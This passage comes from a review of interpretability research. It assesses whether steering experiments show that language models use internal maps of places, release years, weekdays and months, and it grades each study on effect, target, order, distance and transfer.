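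*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that patches in the middle layers reliably shifted answers about paths through space toward the path in the other prompt. Overall, it still concludes that the spatial information in such models is fragmented and weakly connected to their decisions.

*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary work on distance in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers gave the model sentences saying that a British town lies some number of miles "from the city of", for 249 towns, and patched in activations from the same sentence with "near". The output became more like the output for "near", especially when the stated distance was several hundred miles. The experiment changes the distance in the sentence but not the town's location. It also measures how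 similar the two sets of probabilities are, not whether the model names a city at the right distance.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) provides the clearest warning about coordinates. It describes a network of the same design as the largest GPT-2, trained on taxi routes that were random walks through the streets of Manhattan. A probe could read an intersection's coordinates with an R² of 0.988, higher than any result for Llama-2. To test the map itself, the researchers inserted the vector for one intersection, gave the model a legal move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. They could redraw the street map from the results.

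This model had learned to navigate by which street leads where. Its vectors for intersections clustered mainly by which moves were legal there, and only weakly by how close the intersections were. The experiment didn't show that the model used the coordinates. A street network and a coordinate grid are both maps of Manhattan, and nearly perfect coordinates can be read from a model that navigates by the street network. If language models represent places partly through borders, regions and neighbors, pushing a city's vector along a longitude direction could fail even though the models have another kind of map.

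*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) has the best questions for testing coordinates, but it doesn't edit the models' internal representations. Park trained small models from scratch on seven kinds of geometric problem about 5,075 real cities, including the distance between two cities, the angle formed by several, and whether two line segments cross. The training data contained only code numbers for the cities and the answers to the problems, not the coordinates. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the first principal components of its representations showed a recognizable map of the world.

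Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and trained the model further on one kind of problem that included them. If the model used the same map for every task, learning the new cities' locations through one task should have been enough for the others. Training on angles helped with the other tasks, but after training on distances, the model could use the new cities only in questions about distance. The tasks may not fully share a map, or the extra training may have stored the new cities somewhere else. Placing a new city's activation directly at the right point on the map would distinguish between these explanations.

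### Grades for the coordinate experiments

The table grades only experiments that changed the coordinates of real places inside a language model.

| Prediction | Chen and colleagues, added classifier | Chen and colleagues, next word | Heinzerling and Inui, longitude | Huang and colleagues, both coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Yes | Yes, but possibly damage | Yes | Yes |
| Target | Partly: the right continent gained, but the top answer stayed | Not tested | Not tested | Partly: about half the swaps |
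| Order | Not tested | Not tested | Weak (0.55) | Not tested |
| Distance | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Transfer | Not tested | Not tested | Unclear, because unrelated numbers moved too | Mostly absent when the search rewarded isolation |

No published experiment seems to have changed a real city's coordinates inside a large language model and then asked the model how far away another city is, in which direction it lies, or which city is nearest. Heinzerling and Inui leave a similar question about birth years open. They ask whether a model answers "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" correctly when its representations of the two men are in the right order along the birth-year direction, and incorrectly when they aren't.

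To apply the same test to places, suppose we shift the model's representation of Madrid 9° east, to a point in the sea off Minorca that a lookup table of cities would not contain. The stated distance from Madrid to Lisbon should rise from about 500 to 1,250 km, and the distance to Naples should fall from about 1,500 to 760 km. If we ask which of Lisbon, Paris and Naples is nearest to Madrid, the answer should change from Lisbon to Naples. A vector that makes large numbers more likely would get the distance to Naples wrong, and one that makes the word "Italy" more likely would get both distances wrong.

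## Testing years

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could read a work's release date from Llama-2's activations, but that didn't show whether the model uses the direction they had found. To find out, they searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed nearly the same way as the probe. Each layer's small network has thousands of neurons. A neuron uses its input weights to compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Depending on the result, it adds more or less of a fixed list of numbers, its output weights, back to the activation. One neuron in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model tracked the release dates of songs, films and books with a correlation of 0.77.

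### Single neurons

The researchers gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token should be the digit for the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token and repeated this for a range of values. For each of the three works they tried, a famous song, a film and a book, changing this one neuron could change the predicted digit. As a control, they used nine other neurons from the same layer, which is about as weak a control as shifting the activations in a random direction.

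A bigger problem is that they fixed the neuron on every token, including the final "19", where the model chooses the next digit. The neuron may simply promote some digits over others at that point. Fixing it only on the title would have been a better test.

Gurnee and Tegmark also set two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten passages where the model's loss rose most. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The largest rise was 2.25, which means the probability fell to about a tenth of its original value. It came after the words "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album", where the next token begins the album's title.

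Only two of the twenty passages stop just before a digit of a year. Most stop before or inside the title of a song, album or film. This could be a sign that the model uses the year, because knowing that a single came out in 1993 helps to work out which album it is from, while a preference for certain digits would not help. But the neurons may also respond to writing about pop music in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the list of the ten worst passages with the same list for other neurons.

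### Steering along the curve

Modell moved whole activations instead of single neurons. The experiment again used Llama 2 7B, with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, half of them kept for testing. At each layer, Modell used the Manifold Probe to fit a curve of years in three dimensions. For 1,400 of the test works, 200 from each decade, Modell added the curve's vector for a target year to the activation at the last token of the title, at a strength of 100. Modell measured success as the total probability the model assigned to release years within two years of the target.

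Without steering, this measure can't exceed about 7 percent on average over the 70 target years, because any one answer is within two years of at most five targets. Perfect steering would score 100 percent.

The success rate peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade in which the work actually came out. It dropped sharply after layer 15, and from layer 20 onward steering did no better than not steering. Both the success rate and the best layer depended heavily on the target year. When Modell charted the model's answers against the targets, the more likely answers formed a diagonal, meaning that later targets tended to produce later answers. Modell describes this as "some success", which seems fair.

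This is better evidence than the neuron experiment because Modell changed the title rather than the token where the model writes its answer. The edit could therefore work only if later tokens picked up the change through attention. The drop after layer 15 fits this explanation, since attention has probably copied the date to later tokens by then.

Only targets in the 1950s made the model noticeably less likely to answer with a year, possibly because their vectors were the longest. Modell measured the vectors from the average of the data, and if recent works outnumber old ones, the 1950s lie farthest from that average. Multiplying the vectors by 100 would then push the activation much farther for 1955 than for 1995. If so, the failures in the 1950s come from the damage done by such a large push and aren't evidence against the timeline.

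The factor of 100 is a concern for the other decades too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared successful steering vectors with the change that an ordinary prompt for the same task produces at the same layer. The vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change for past tenses in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long for Spanish translation in a Llama model. At natural length, they had almost no effect. A large steering vector can therefore produce the right answer without recreating any state that the model normally uses. To test Modell's curve at natural scale, we could subtract the vector for a song's own year and add the vector for the target year, both at a strength of 1.

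### Years or decades?

A model could also score fairly high on Modell's measure without a timeline that distinguishes single years. Suppose a push sets only the decade, and the model then picks a year from that decade at random. A target of 1985 would score 50 percent, because five of the ten possible answers lie within two years of it. A target of 1980 would score 30 percent, and the average over the decade would be 44 percent. If success is consistently higher in the middle of decades than at their edges, the model is probably using decades.

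Modell took the five features of the date that a linear probe could predict best at layer 16 and rotated them so that each was close to zero for most years. The rotated features roughly separated the decades, though the probe predicted them only moderately well (R² between 0.34 and 0.44).

Modell also fitted a surface to 17,381 places in the United States, and the same procedure gave a similar result. Many of the rotated features picked out a single state. For release dates, the easiest feature to read was almost exactly the year, but for places it was neither latitude nor longitude. This supports the worry that language models store places partly by region. Modell didn't steer the places, so we don't know whether the model uses this map.

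### Moving a date or promoting its digits

Years are a useful test case because the answer is a number. If we shift the model's internal location for a city eastward, the model may keep naming the same country even when the shift is large. If we shift its internal representation of a date, each one-year change can alter the year it gives, so we can read order and distance directly from the answers.

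The same feature is also a weakness, because text often gives a year right after a title, so the activation at the end of a title may already make particular digits more likely. The average activation for works from 1985 would then make "1985" more likely. Adding it to another title's activation could make the model write "1985" without changing the work's position on any internal timeline, and the answers would still be in the right order and correctly spaced.

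The wrong answers provide an easy check. If we steer toward 1989 and the model has a timeline, its misses should fall on 1988 and 1990. If the vector promotes digits, many misses should fall on years such as 1979 and 1999, which share three digits with 1989.

A transfer test is more decisive. "Bohemian Rhapsody" came out in 1975, when its writer, Freddie Mercury, was 29. ABBA's "Dancing Queen" came out in 1976. Suppose we shift the model's internal release date for "Bohemian Rhapsody" ten years later and ask the model four questions.

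| Question | Usual answer | If the date has moved | If the push only promotes "1985" |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did "Bohemian Rhapsody" come out? | 1975 | 1985 | 1985 |
| Which came out first, "Bohemian Rhapsody" or "Dancing Queen"? | "Bohemian Rhapsody" | "Dancing Queen" | "Bohemian Rhapsody" |
| How old was Freddie Mercury when it came out? | 29 | 39 | 29, or stray digits |
| How many years before 2020 did it come out? | 45 | 35 | 45, or stray digits |

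The age should rise and the number of years before 2020 should fall, so a vector that makes all numbers larger would also fail. As with Madrid and Vienna, moving "Dancing Queen" ten years earlier should change the second answer too.

Shih and colleagues used the same logic in a setting where they knew what the model should answer after each edit. They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves in two small mathematical systems and to write down the state after each move. Then they edited the model's internal record of the current state. In one model, the next answer was correct for the edited state 80 percent of the time in one system and 91 percent in the other, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match, which could not have happened if the edit only promoted a particular answer. Changing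 the question in the test with the two songs serves the same purpose as changing the move here.

### Who was born first?

No published experiment seems to have run this test on songs, films or books. The nearest one compares people's birth years. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They used partial least squares to find a direction for birth years, as Heinzerling and Inui had done when they shifted the birth years that models stated. They then pushed the second person's activation along that direction and counted how often the answer changed between yes and no.

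In Llama 3 8B, pushes along the directions for birth and death years changed many more answers than random pushes did, but only in about the first half of the layers. The same pattern appeared for birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Making digits more likely can't explain a change from yes to no, so this is the best evidence so far that models use a person's birth or death year to answer questions other than "when?"

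But El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every change, whatever its direction. Making Messi younger should turn "no" into "yes" and never the reverse, so counting only the predicted changes would have been much more informative. The push might also make one of the two words more likely regardless of the question. Asking "Was Cristiano born after Messi?" as well would reveal this, because the same push should then have the opposite effect. The models also weren't very good at the task. With the best of ten prompts, Llama 3 was right about 75 percent of the time and Qwen 58 percent, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

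The researchers also shifted the internal representation of latitude and asked which of two places was farther north. This is a partial exception to the lack of such tests for places. However, the difference in effect between their direction and a random one was smaller than for years, and Llama 3 answered only 56 percent of the questions correctly without any edit.

The choice of probe can decide whether such an experiment works. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found that a birth-year probe fitted without a penalty on large weights predicted the year well, but changing the activation along its direction had no effect. When they added a suitable penalty, swapping two people's activations along one direction roughly halved the squared error in the stated decade.

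### Moving the date of the question

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used pairs of prompts that differ only in the year. For example, the answer to "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but with 2020 it is Juventus. They copied the activation at the end of the name from one run into the other. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this made the answer for the year the activation came from more likely and the original answer less likely. It barely affected the answers for other years.

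The answer is a name, so again digits can't explain the result. But the result doesn't suggest a shared timeline. If the name's activation held a general code for 2010, the typical difference between 2010 and 2020, measured on other subjects, should have worked for Ronaldo too. It produced at most about a quarter of the patch's effect. Most of what the patch carried was specific to Ronaldo in that year, as we would expect from a lookup table with a row for each person and date. The model could still use a timeline elsewhere, because the final token also gets the year directly from the prompt.

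Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, tried to shift the date that Llama 2 takes to be the present. Asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the 7B model named Yoshihide Suga. After they added a vector for 2022, it named Fumio Kishida, who held the office that year. Across many such questions, the vectors improved scores by up to 10 percentage points compared with the plain question. But they made the vectors by running phrases such as "2022" through the model, and added them at the start of the prompt. This is close to writing the year into the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about whether the years form a line. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, steered models along a curve through four eras of English, from Old to Modern, and got words like "thou" and "hath". These eras last centuries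 and differ in style, so the curve is a poor test of dates.

Models may not have a single internal current year to shift. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the year a model states when asked with the year at which it switches from past to future tense, as in "In 1960 there was" and "In 2050 there will". They trained a small OLMo model to use a current year given in its prompt and tried 351 different years. The stated year matched the prompt 94.6 percent of the time, but the year implied by its tense matched only 1.7 percent of the time. Editing the model's weights could change either year while leaving the other almost unchanged.

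Verb tense does depend on a direction for years in a larger OLMo model. Van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a single such direction at the last token of the year. Swapping two prompts' positions along it changed the tense as predicted, and the search found no such direction in a model with random weights. Tense only shows whether a year is before or after the present, so this experiment can't test distance. In early layers, the swap also worked more than 90 percent of the time with four-digit numbers that weren't dates, so the direction may represent a number's size in those layers and a time in later ones.

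### Grades for the experiments on years

| Prediction | Gurnee and Tegmark, one neuron | Modell, release dates | El-Shangiti and colleagues, birth and death years | Niwa and colleagues, year of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target | Not scored | Partly | Not tested, because any change counted | Yes, but by replacing the whole activation |
| Order | Not scored | Yes, on average | Not tested | Not tested |
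| Distance | Not tested | Partly, but setting the decade might be enough | Not tested | Not tested |
| Transfer | Not tested | Not tested | Partly: comparisons changed, in an unknown direction | Weak: a shared shift gave at most a quarter of the effect |

Modell's results for order and distance are better than any for longitude, but digit promotion could have produced them. El-Shangiti and colleagues avoided that problem but didn't check whether the answers changed in the right direction. Using Modell's curve with their kind of question and scoring only the predicted changes would fill most of the gaps in the table.

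## Testing weekdays and months

Dates and longitudes vary continuously, but there are only seven days of the week, and they repeat. In several language models, the activations for the days form a ring in calendar order. Points between Monday and Tuesday on the ring could represent something, such as Monday evening or uncertainty about which of the two days it is. Or the ring could be seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. We can test this by moving an activation part of the way from one day to the next.

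### An automatic search for rings

Engels and colleagues found the rings without using labels for days or months. They started with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. To rebuild points all around a ring, an autoencoder tends to learn many vectors that point in slightly different directions within the ring's plane. So Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary vectors with similar directions and plotted the activations that each group rebuilt.

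In GPT-2 Small, they sorted about 25,000 vectors into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups by eye. They found rings for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. They also scored each group on whether it needs two dimensions. A ring does, because a point's position along one axis leaves at most two possible positions along the other. Latitude and longitude don't form a single two-dimensional feature under the paper's definition, because a place's latitude tells us almost nothing about its longitude. The definition also excludes combinations of features that never occur together. The groups for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

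Engels and colleagues then asked three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the rings but does no better than guessing on these questions, so the interventions below concern the larger models.

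### Changing the day in the question

For each of the 49 weekday questions, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day to the six other positions on the ring and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this shifted the answer toward the predicted day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The result was clearest for weekdays.

Moving the day on the ring usually worked better than replacing the top five principal components, even though those components contain the ring. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the first method averaged out any other copies of the original day.

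The autoencoder provides better evidence. Engels and colleagues also fitted a probe restricted to the plane that the autoencoder search had found in Mistral's layer 8. At that layer, patching with the ordinary probe left the target day's logit an average of 2.58 above the original answer's, compared with 2.01 for the restricted probe. When they used the same two probes at layer 6, the ordinary one failed completely, but the restricted one still gave a lead of 2.32. The autoencoder was trained on general text, so Mistral seems to use much the same ring for weekday arithmetic as for processing ordinary text.

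They also tried positions that no weekday occupies. In layer 5 of Mistral, they placed the day at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the ring's radius, and recorded the model's most likely answer each time. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. This result supports the order prediction, but the most likely answer can only change in jumps, so the experiment can't show whether the model treats the ring as continuous.

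Mistral's ordinary mistakes also follow calendar order. In the results from Engels and colleagues, 13 of its 18 wrong weekdays are exactly one day early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months are one month early. If it picked wrong days at random, only about three of the 18 would be one day early. The mistakes are evidence that calendar order matters somewhere in the computation, but not necessarily on the ring, because miscounting the interval would produce the same pattern. Of Llama's 20 wrong weekdays, 18 are "Tuesday" or "Thursday", which looks more like a preference for certain words.

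Phrases like "very early on Tuesday" cause small shifts in Mistral's activations. Engels and colleagues took these shifts as a sign that the ring represents time continuously, but they didn't check whether the shifts affect anything the model says about time.

### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft and colleagues compared two curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew the activation curve through the average activations for each answer at layer 28. They drew the output curve through the model's average probabilities for each answer, such as a high probability for Friday with most of the rest on Thursday and Saturday. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance,

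d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2,

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 when p and q have no possible answers in common.

They made three comparisons between the curves. First, they correlated distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve. Second, they steered from one answer to another and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. Third, they searched for activations that would produce a path along the output curve. Each cell below gives the result for the curve first and for a straight line second.

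| Answers | Correlation of distances | Deviation of outputs while steering | Match when working backward (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99; 0.89 | 0.34; 0.93 | 0.77; 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89; 0.53 | 0.36; 1.09 | 0.75; 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999; 0.71 | 2.42; 6.95 | 0.78; 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999; 0.36 | 5.21; 13.49 | 0.47; 0.24 |

The correlations are weaker evidence of an internal layout than they seem. Suppose the days had random labels, each equally far from all the others. If we join these labels in calendar order with a smooth closed curve, every step along it has the same length, so Wednesday is twice as far from Monday along the curve as Tuesday is. The outputs would give nearly the same distances, because each puts most of its probability on a different day. The correlation would therefore be close to 1 even though the labels had no layout.

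Wurgaft and colleagues took the order of weekdays and months from the activations, so finding calendar order there is a real result. They supplied the order of letters and ages themselves, which almost guaranteed a correlation near 1. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) later confirmed the weekday result in the same model. Of the 360 possible closed loops through the seven average weekday activations, the shortest was the one in calendar order.

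When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved gradually to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and near the middle of the line, words other than weekdays sometimes became more probable than any single day. The deviation in the table is the sum of the distances from each steered output p to the nearest point q on the output curve, where the distance is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). For example, an even split between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from certainty about Monday.

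The curve had to pass through the neighboring days because Wurgaft and colleagues drew it through those days' average activations. Random labels joined in calendar order would give the same sequence. Straight-line steering also replaced more of the activation, which is a problem for the comparison of deviations. We could estimate how much this matters from the two ends of each path, where both methods set the 64 retained components to the same values, so any difference in deviation must come from the rest of the activation.

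The jumps along the straight line are more informative. If the days lay on a flat ring and only the angle mattered, a straight path from Monday to Thursday would still cross the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday, though quickly. If the probability skips those days, the states at layer 28 are probably separated in more than two dimensions, as separate labels would be.

The smoothness between days is also uncertain, because Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 prompts at each point. If each prompt's answer jumped from Monday to Tuesday at a slightly different place, the average would still change smoothly.

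The backward search started from a straight line and never used the activation curve, yet it ended up much closer to that curve than the line was. This is the best of the three results, because many different activations could have produced the same outputs. But R² measured differences only in the directions the curve runs along, so the search could have moved away from the curve in other directions without lowering the score. And to make the model output "Tuesday", the search had to find an activation close enough to the usual one for Tuesday, which would also be true if the model used a lookup table.

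### Grids learned from the prompt

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment with a layout that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the 25 points of a grid. Then they gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. As the model reads such a walk, its activations for the words take on the grid's layout, and it learns to predict neighboring words.

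Distances along a surface fitted to the activations correlated at 0.99 with distances along the corresponding surface for the outputs. Steering along one axis of the grid changed the row of the predictions and left the column almost unchanged, and steering along the other axis did the reverse. An 81-point grid wrapped into a cylinder gave similar results. The ordinary meanings of the words can't explain the layout, but the researchers had used the true grid coordinates to fit the surface. Their steering therefore passed through neighboring points for the same reason that steering along the alphabet passed through neighboring letters.

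A model could also do this task by storing a list of neighbors for each word. Testing whether it has a usable grid would require a different question, such as how many steps separate "film" from "rain". Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that open models had trouble applying structures learned from a prompt to simple new tasks, even when their activations contained those structures. The best closed models of early 2026 were also unreliable.

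### Steps near the input

Gupta and colleagues also steered around a weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B, but they changed the day itself, near the start of the computation. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and changed the activation for "Monday" in layer 2. If a is the original activation, c is the average for Monday and s(u) is the point at position u on the fitted ring, the new activation is

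x = a + s(u) − c.

This moves the day by a natural amount and keeps everything else about the sentence. As they moved the day around the ring at a constant speed, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed rapidly in between. When they steered at layer 28, the change was much smoother. With the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, changing the starting day at layer 2 likewise made the output change in steps, while changing the answer at layer 28 made it change smoothly.

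They also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 changes the activation at layer 28. The table gives the sensitivity at points between weekdays divided by the sensitivity at weekdays, so 1 means no difference. They took the readings for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, at a comparable depth.

| Direction of the tiny change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
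| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the center | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

In Llama and Mistral, the regions of low sensitivity extend inward and outward from each day like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the study its title. The effect is large only for movement around the ring. When all directions are included, Llama is only 12 percent more sensitive between days than at them.

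Steps might appear simply because the model has seven separate words for the days. To test this, Gupta and colleagues chose sentences where the next word is rarely a weekday (a total probability of 2.1 percent, compared with 73.9 percent in the arithmetic questions). They also removed the weekday names from the output before measuring how much it changed. The pattern became much weaker but didn't disappear, and it also appeared in random sets of other words, so the names account for only part of the effect.

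A more serious difficulty is that trained models respond to many kinds of change in steps. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations gradually from one prompt to another and typically found a single sharp boundary between two stable regions. Models with random weights had no such regions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that activations in six models resist small pushes. They measured the response near the output because this resistance is known to grow with the number of layers between the push and the measurement.

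The steps around the ring don't by themselves show that the model represents weekdays as discrete. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, note that flat regions raise questions about how models represent continuous features. We need to run the same test on a quantity that varies continuously. The mean of the number lists used by Sarfati and colleagues would be a good choice, because it can take any value between 300 and 700. We can also build a probe for a mean of 350 by interpolating between other probes. If early steering of the mean also gave steps, the steps in the weekday experiment would be weak evidence that the model represents weekdays as discrete.

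### Why the layer matters

The two steering experiments can both be right because they changed different things. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) measured where each kind of change works. They asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models about months, weekdays and clock hours. They steered the models by adding differences between average activations, either at the month's token to change the starting month or at the last token to change the answer.

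Changes to the starting month mattered in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changes to the answer mattered in roughly the last third. The switch was sharp and came at about the same depth in all three tasks. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered the model on the weekday questions. Moving the starting day gave the right new answer about 70 percent of the time up to layer 14, but never from layer 22 on. Moving the state at the last token never worked before layer 18, but worked 83 percent of the time by layer 31.

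Wurgaft and colleagues therefore shifted the model's representation of the answer, after the model had done nearly all its computation. Gupta and colleagues saw the steps when they shifted the representation of the day in the question. Later layers can amplify some differences in the starting day and suppress others, but near the output little computation remains to do this.

Haim and McNamee also found that in the late layers, changing the direction of the last token's activation was enough to change the answer, while changing only its length had almost no effect. If the activation h has length ‖h‖ and direction ĥ, the model's scores for the possible next tokens are roughly W‖h‖ĥ, where W holds the tokens' weights. The length multiplies every score by the same amount, so it can't change which one is highest. When the direction changes gradually, so do the scores. We would therefore expect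 smooth answers at layer 28 whether or not the model represents the week as continuous.

In their experiments, changing only the direction of the starting month's activation mostly failed, even in early layers. This is puzzling because Engels and colleagues had succeeded by replacing the whole activation in those layers. Activations for two month names probably have similar lengths, so the two methods should have had similar effects.

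The comparison between layers 2 and 28 also changes both the depth and the token. Steering the starting day at several depths and measuring at the same later layer each time would show how much of the difference comes from depth alone.

### Does anything lie between the days?

A ring could still be continuous if ordinary text produced meaningful activations between the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues checked time of day first, using sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday." The activation varied with clock time mostly along a separate direction, at 88° to the plane of the ring. Within the plane, early hours moved the activation toward the previous day and late hours toward the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart.

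If the ring represented time continuously and each weekday's usual position stood for noon, 11 p.m. would be 11/24 of the way to the next day, or about 24° around the ring. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the position about as much as phrases like "late evening" did. The small shifts that Engels and colleagues saw may therefore have little to do with time.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the model uses position on the ring to predict the time. They gave it 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted.

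| Change to the weekday's activation | Shift in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Up to halfway to a neighboring day on the ring | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Random direction, same length | Less than 0.03 hours |
| From "late" to "early", outside the ring, same length | 1.8 hours earlier |
| From "early" to "late", outside the ring, same length | 1.1 hours later |

If weekdays lay on a continuous ring, a push of half a day along it should move the predicted hour by 12 hours, but the prediction moved by about a minute. A push of the same length in the other direction did change the predicted hour, so the weekday's activation can influence the hour and the push was large enough to do it. This makes the result the strongest evidence against the claim that time of day fills the gaps between weekdays.

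Uncertainty was the other candidate, since a model unsure whether a flight leaves on Monday or Wednesday might have an activation near Tuesday, or elsewhere on the arc between them. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and recorded the activation at the final period. As the wording became less certain, the activation moved toward the center of the ring, staying close to the line between the center and one of the two days. For days two apart, such as Monday and Wednesday, its average distance from the center fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The average of all the activations for an evenly balanced sentence would have been between the two days, although few individual activations were there.

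Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern, though for neighboring days the two groups were too close together to separate clearly. Wurgaft and colleagues had also found signs that uncertainty has its own dimension. When they asked a larger Llama model to add as many as 20 days, the answers formed a stack of rings. Larger numbers and less certain answers were on different rings from smaller numbers. Steering around a single ring kept the days in order.

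Testing at the final period may miss the main place where the model represents the day. Gupta and colleagues found that, in natural text, the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at positions after the weekday, where the day also becomes hard to read.

Finally, they looked for what else might fill the gaps. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The raw activations spread into the gaps, with a typical scatter of 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighboring days. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other weekdays and found that the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted this shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared. The subtraction would not have hidden a rotation of the ring, so context rarely seems to move Monday partway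 toward Tuesday.

This search could still have missed time of day. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday evening", and the activation for "Monday" can't reflect a word that comes later. The clock-time sentences avoid this problem by putting the time first.

Engels and colleagues found that Mistral represents "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues tested only the names of the days, so they would not have seen this. But a word that covers two neighboring days is another separate state, and its position doesn't make the rest of the ring continuous. We could move the representation of Saturday halfway to Sunday and check whether the model starts to treat it as "weekend".

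### Seven states in order

| Prediction | Engels and colleagues, starting day | Wurgaft and colleagues, answer at layer 28 | Gupta and colleagues, starting day at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target | Yes, on average | Yes, but close to choosing the answer by hand | Yes, about 70% of the time |
| Order | Yes, by angle | Yes, but they drew the curve through neighboring days | Yes, in steps |
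| Distance | For whole days only | Smooth between days, but near the output | For whole days only |
| Transfer | Not tested | Not tested | No, for time of day |

For weekdays, the evidence supports a set of seven states in calendar order. Moving the starting day to another position changes the answer to the one that arithmetic predicts, so the models do use these states. There is little evidence that positions between the days mean anything. Gupta and colleagues note that the high sensitivity between days could partly reflect how they drew the curve, since a different curve would pass through different activations. They don't claim to know what causes the flat regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks activations that ordinary text produces. Weekdays may also be an unusually discrete case. The results on clock time don't depend on sensitivity, so these doubts affect them less.

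The conclusion for months is weaker. Wurgaft and colleagues found a smooth transition between months, but again only near the output, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests of Gupta and colleagues on months. Months may be a better place to look for continuity, because people often write about dates within them. January 28, for example, is nearly February, and a model could use that to answer questions about the weather or school holidays. If moving the model's representation of January toward February changed those answers gradually, the ring of months would represent points within months as well as the twelve names.

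Even for weekdays, a model could use seven states that lie in order without using the order itself. A lookup table that used the nearest of seven labels would also pass the tests of effect, target and order, and its answers would change in steps, but its success on ordinary questions wouldn't depend on how the labels were arranged. The real ring's uneven spacing can help distinguish the two cases, since neighboring days are 44° apart in some places and 60° in others. If a model calculates with these angles, the uneven gaps should cause predictable mistakes, and evening them out should make its answers more accurate.

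## Does the circle do the calendar arithmetic?

Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the months form a circle, which suits a calendar where January follows December. The model seems to read each month from its place on the circle without using the circle to count. To work out which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues established this by moving internal states between month questions and plain sums.

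### Two ways to get from August to February

On a circle of twelve months, each month is a step of 30°. If January is at 30°, August is at 240°. Adding six months to August means turning another 180°, to 420°, which is one full circle plus 60°, the position of February. Passing December requires no extra step. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a small network, trained only on sums that start again from zero at a fixed number, that represents numbers as angles and adds them. It was therefore natural to expect language models to use their month circles in the same way.

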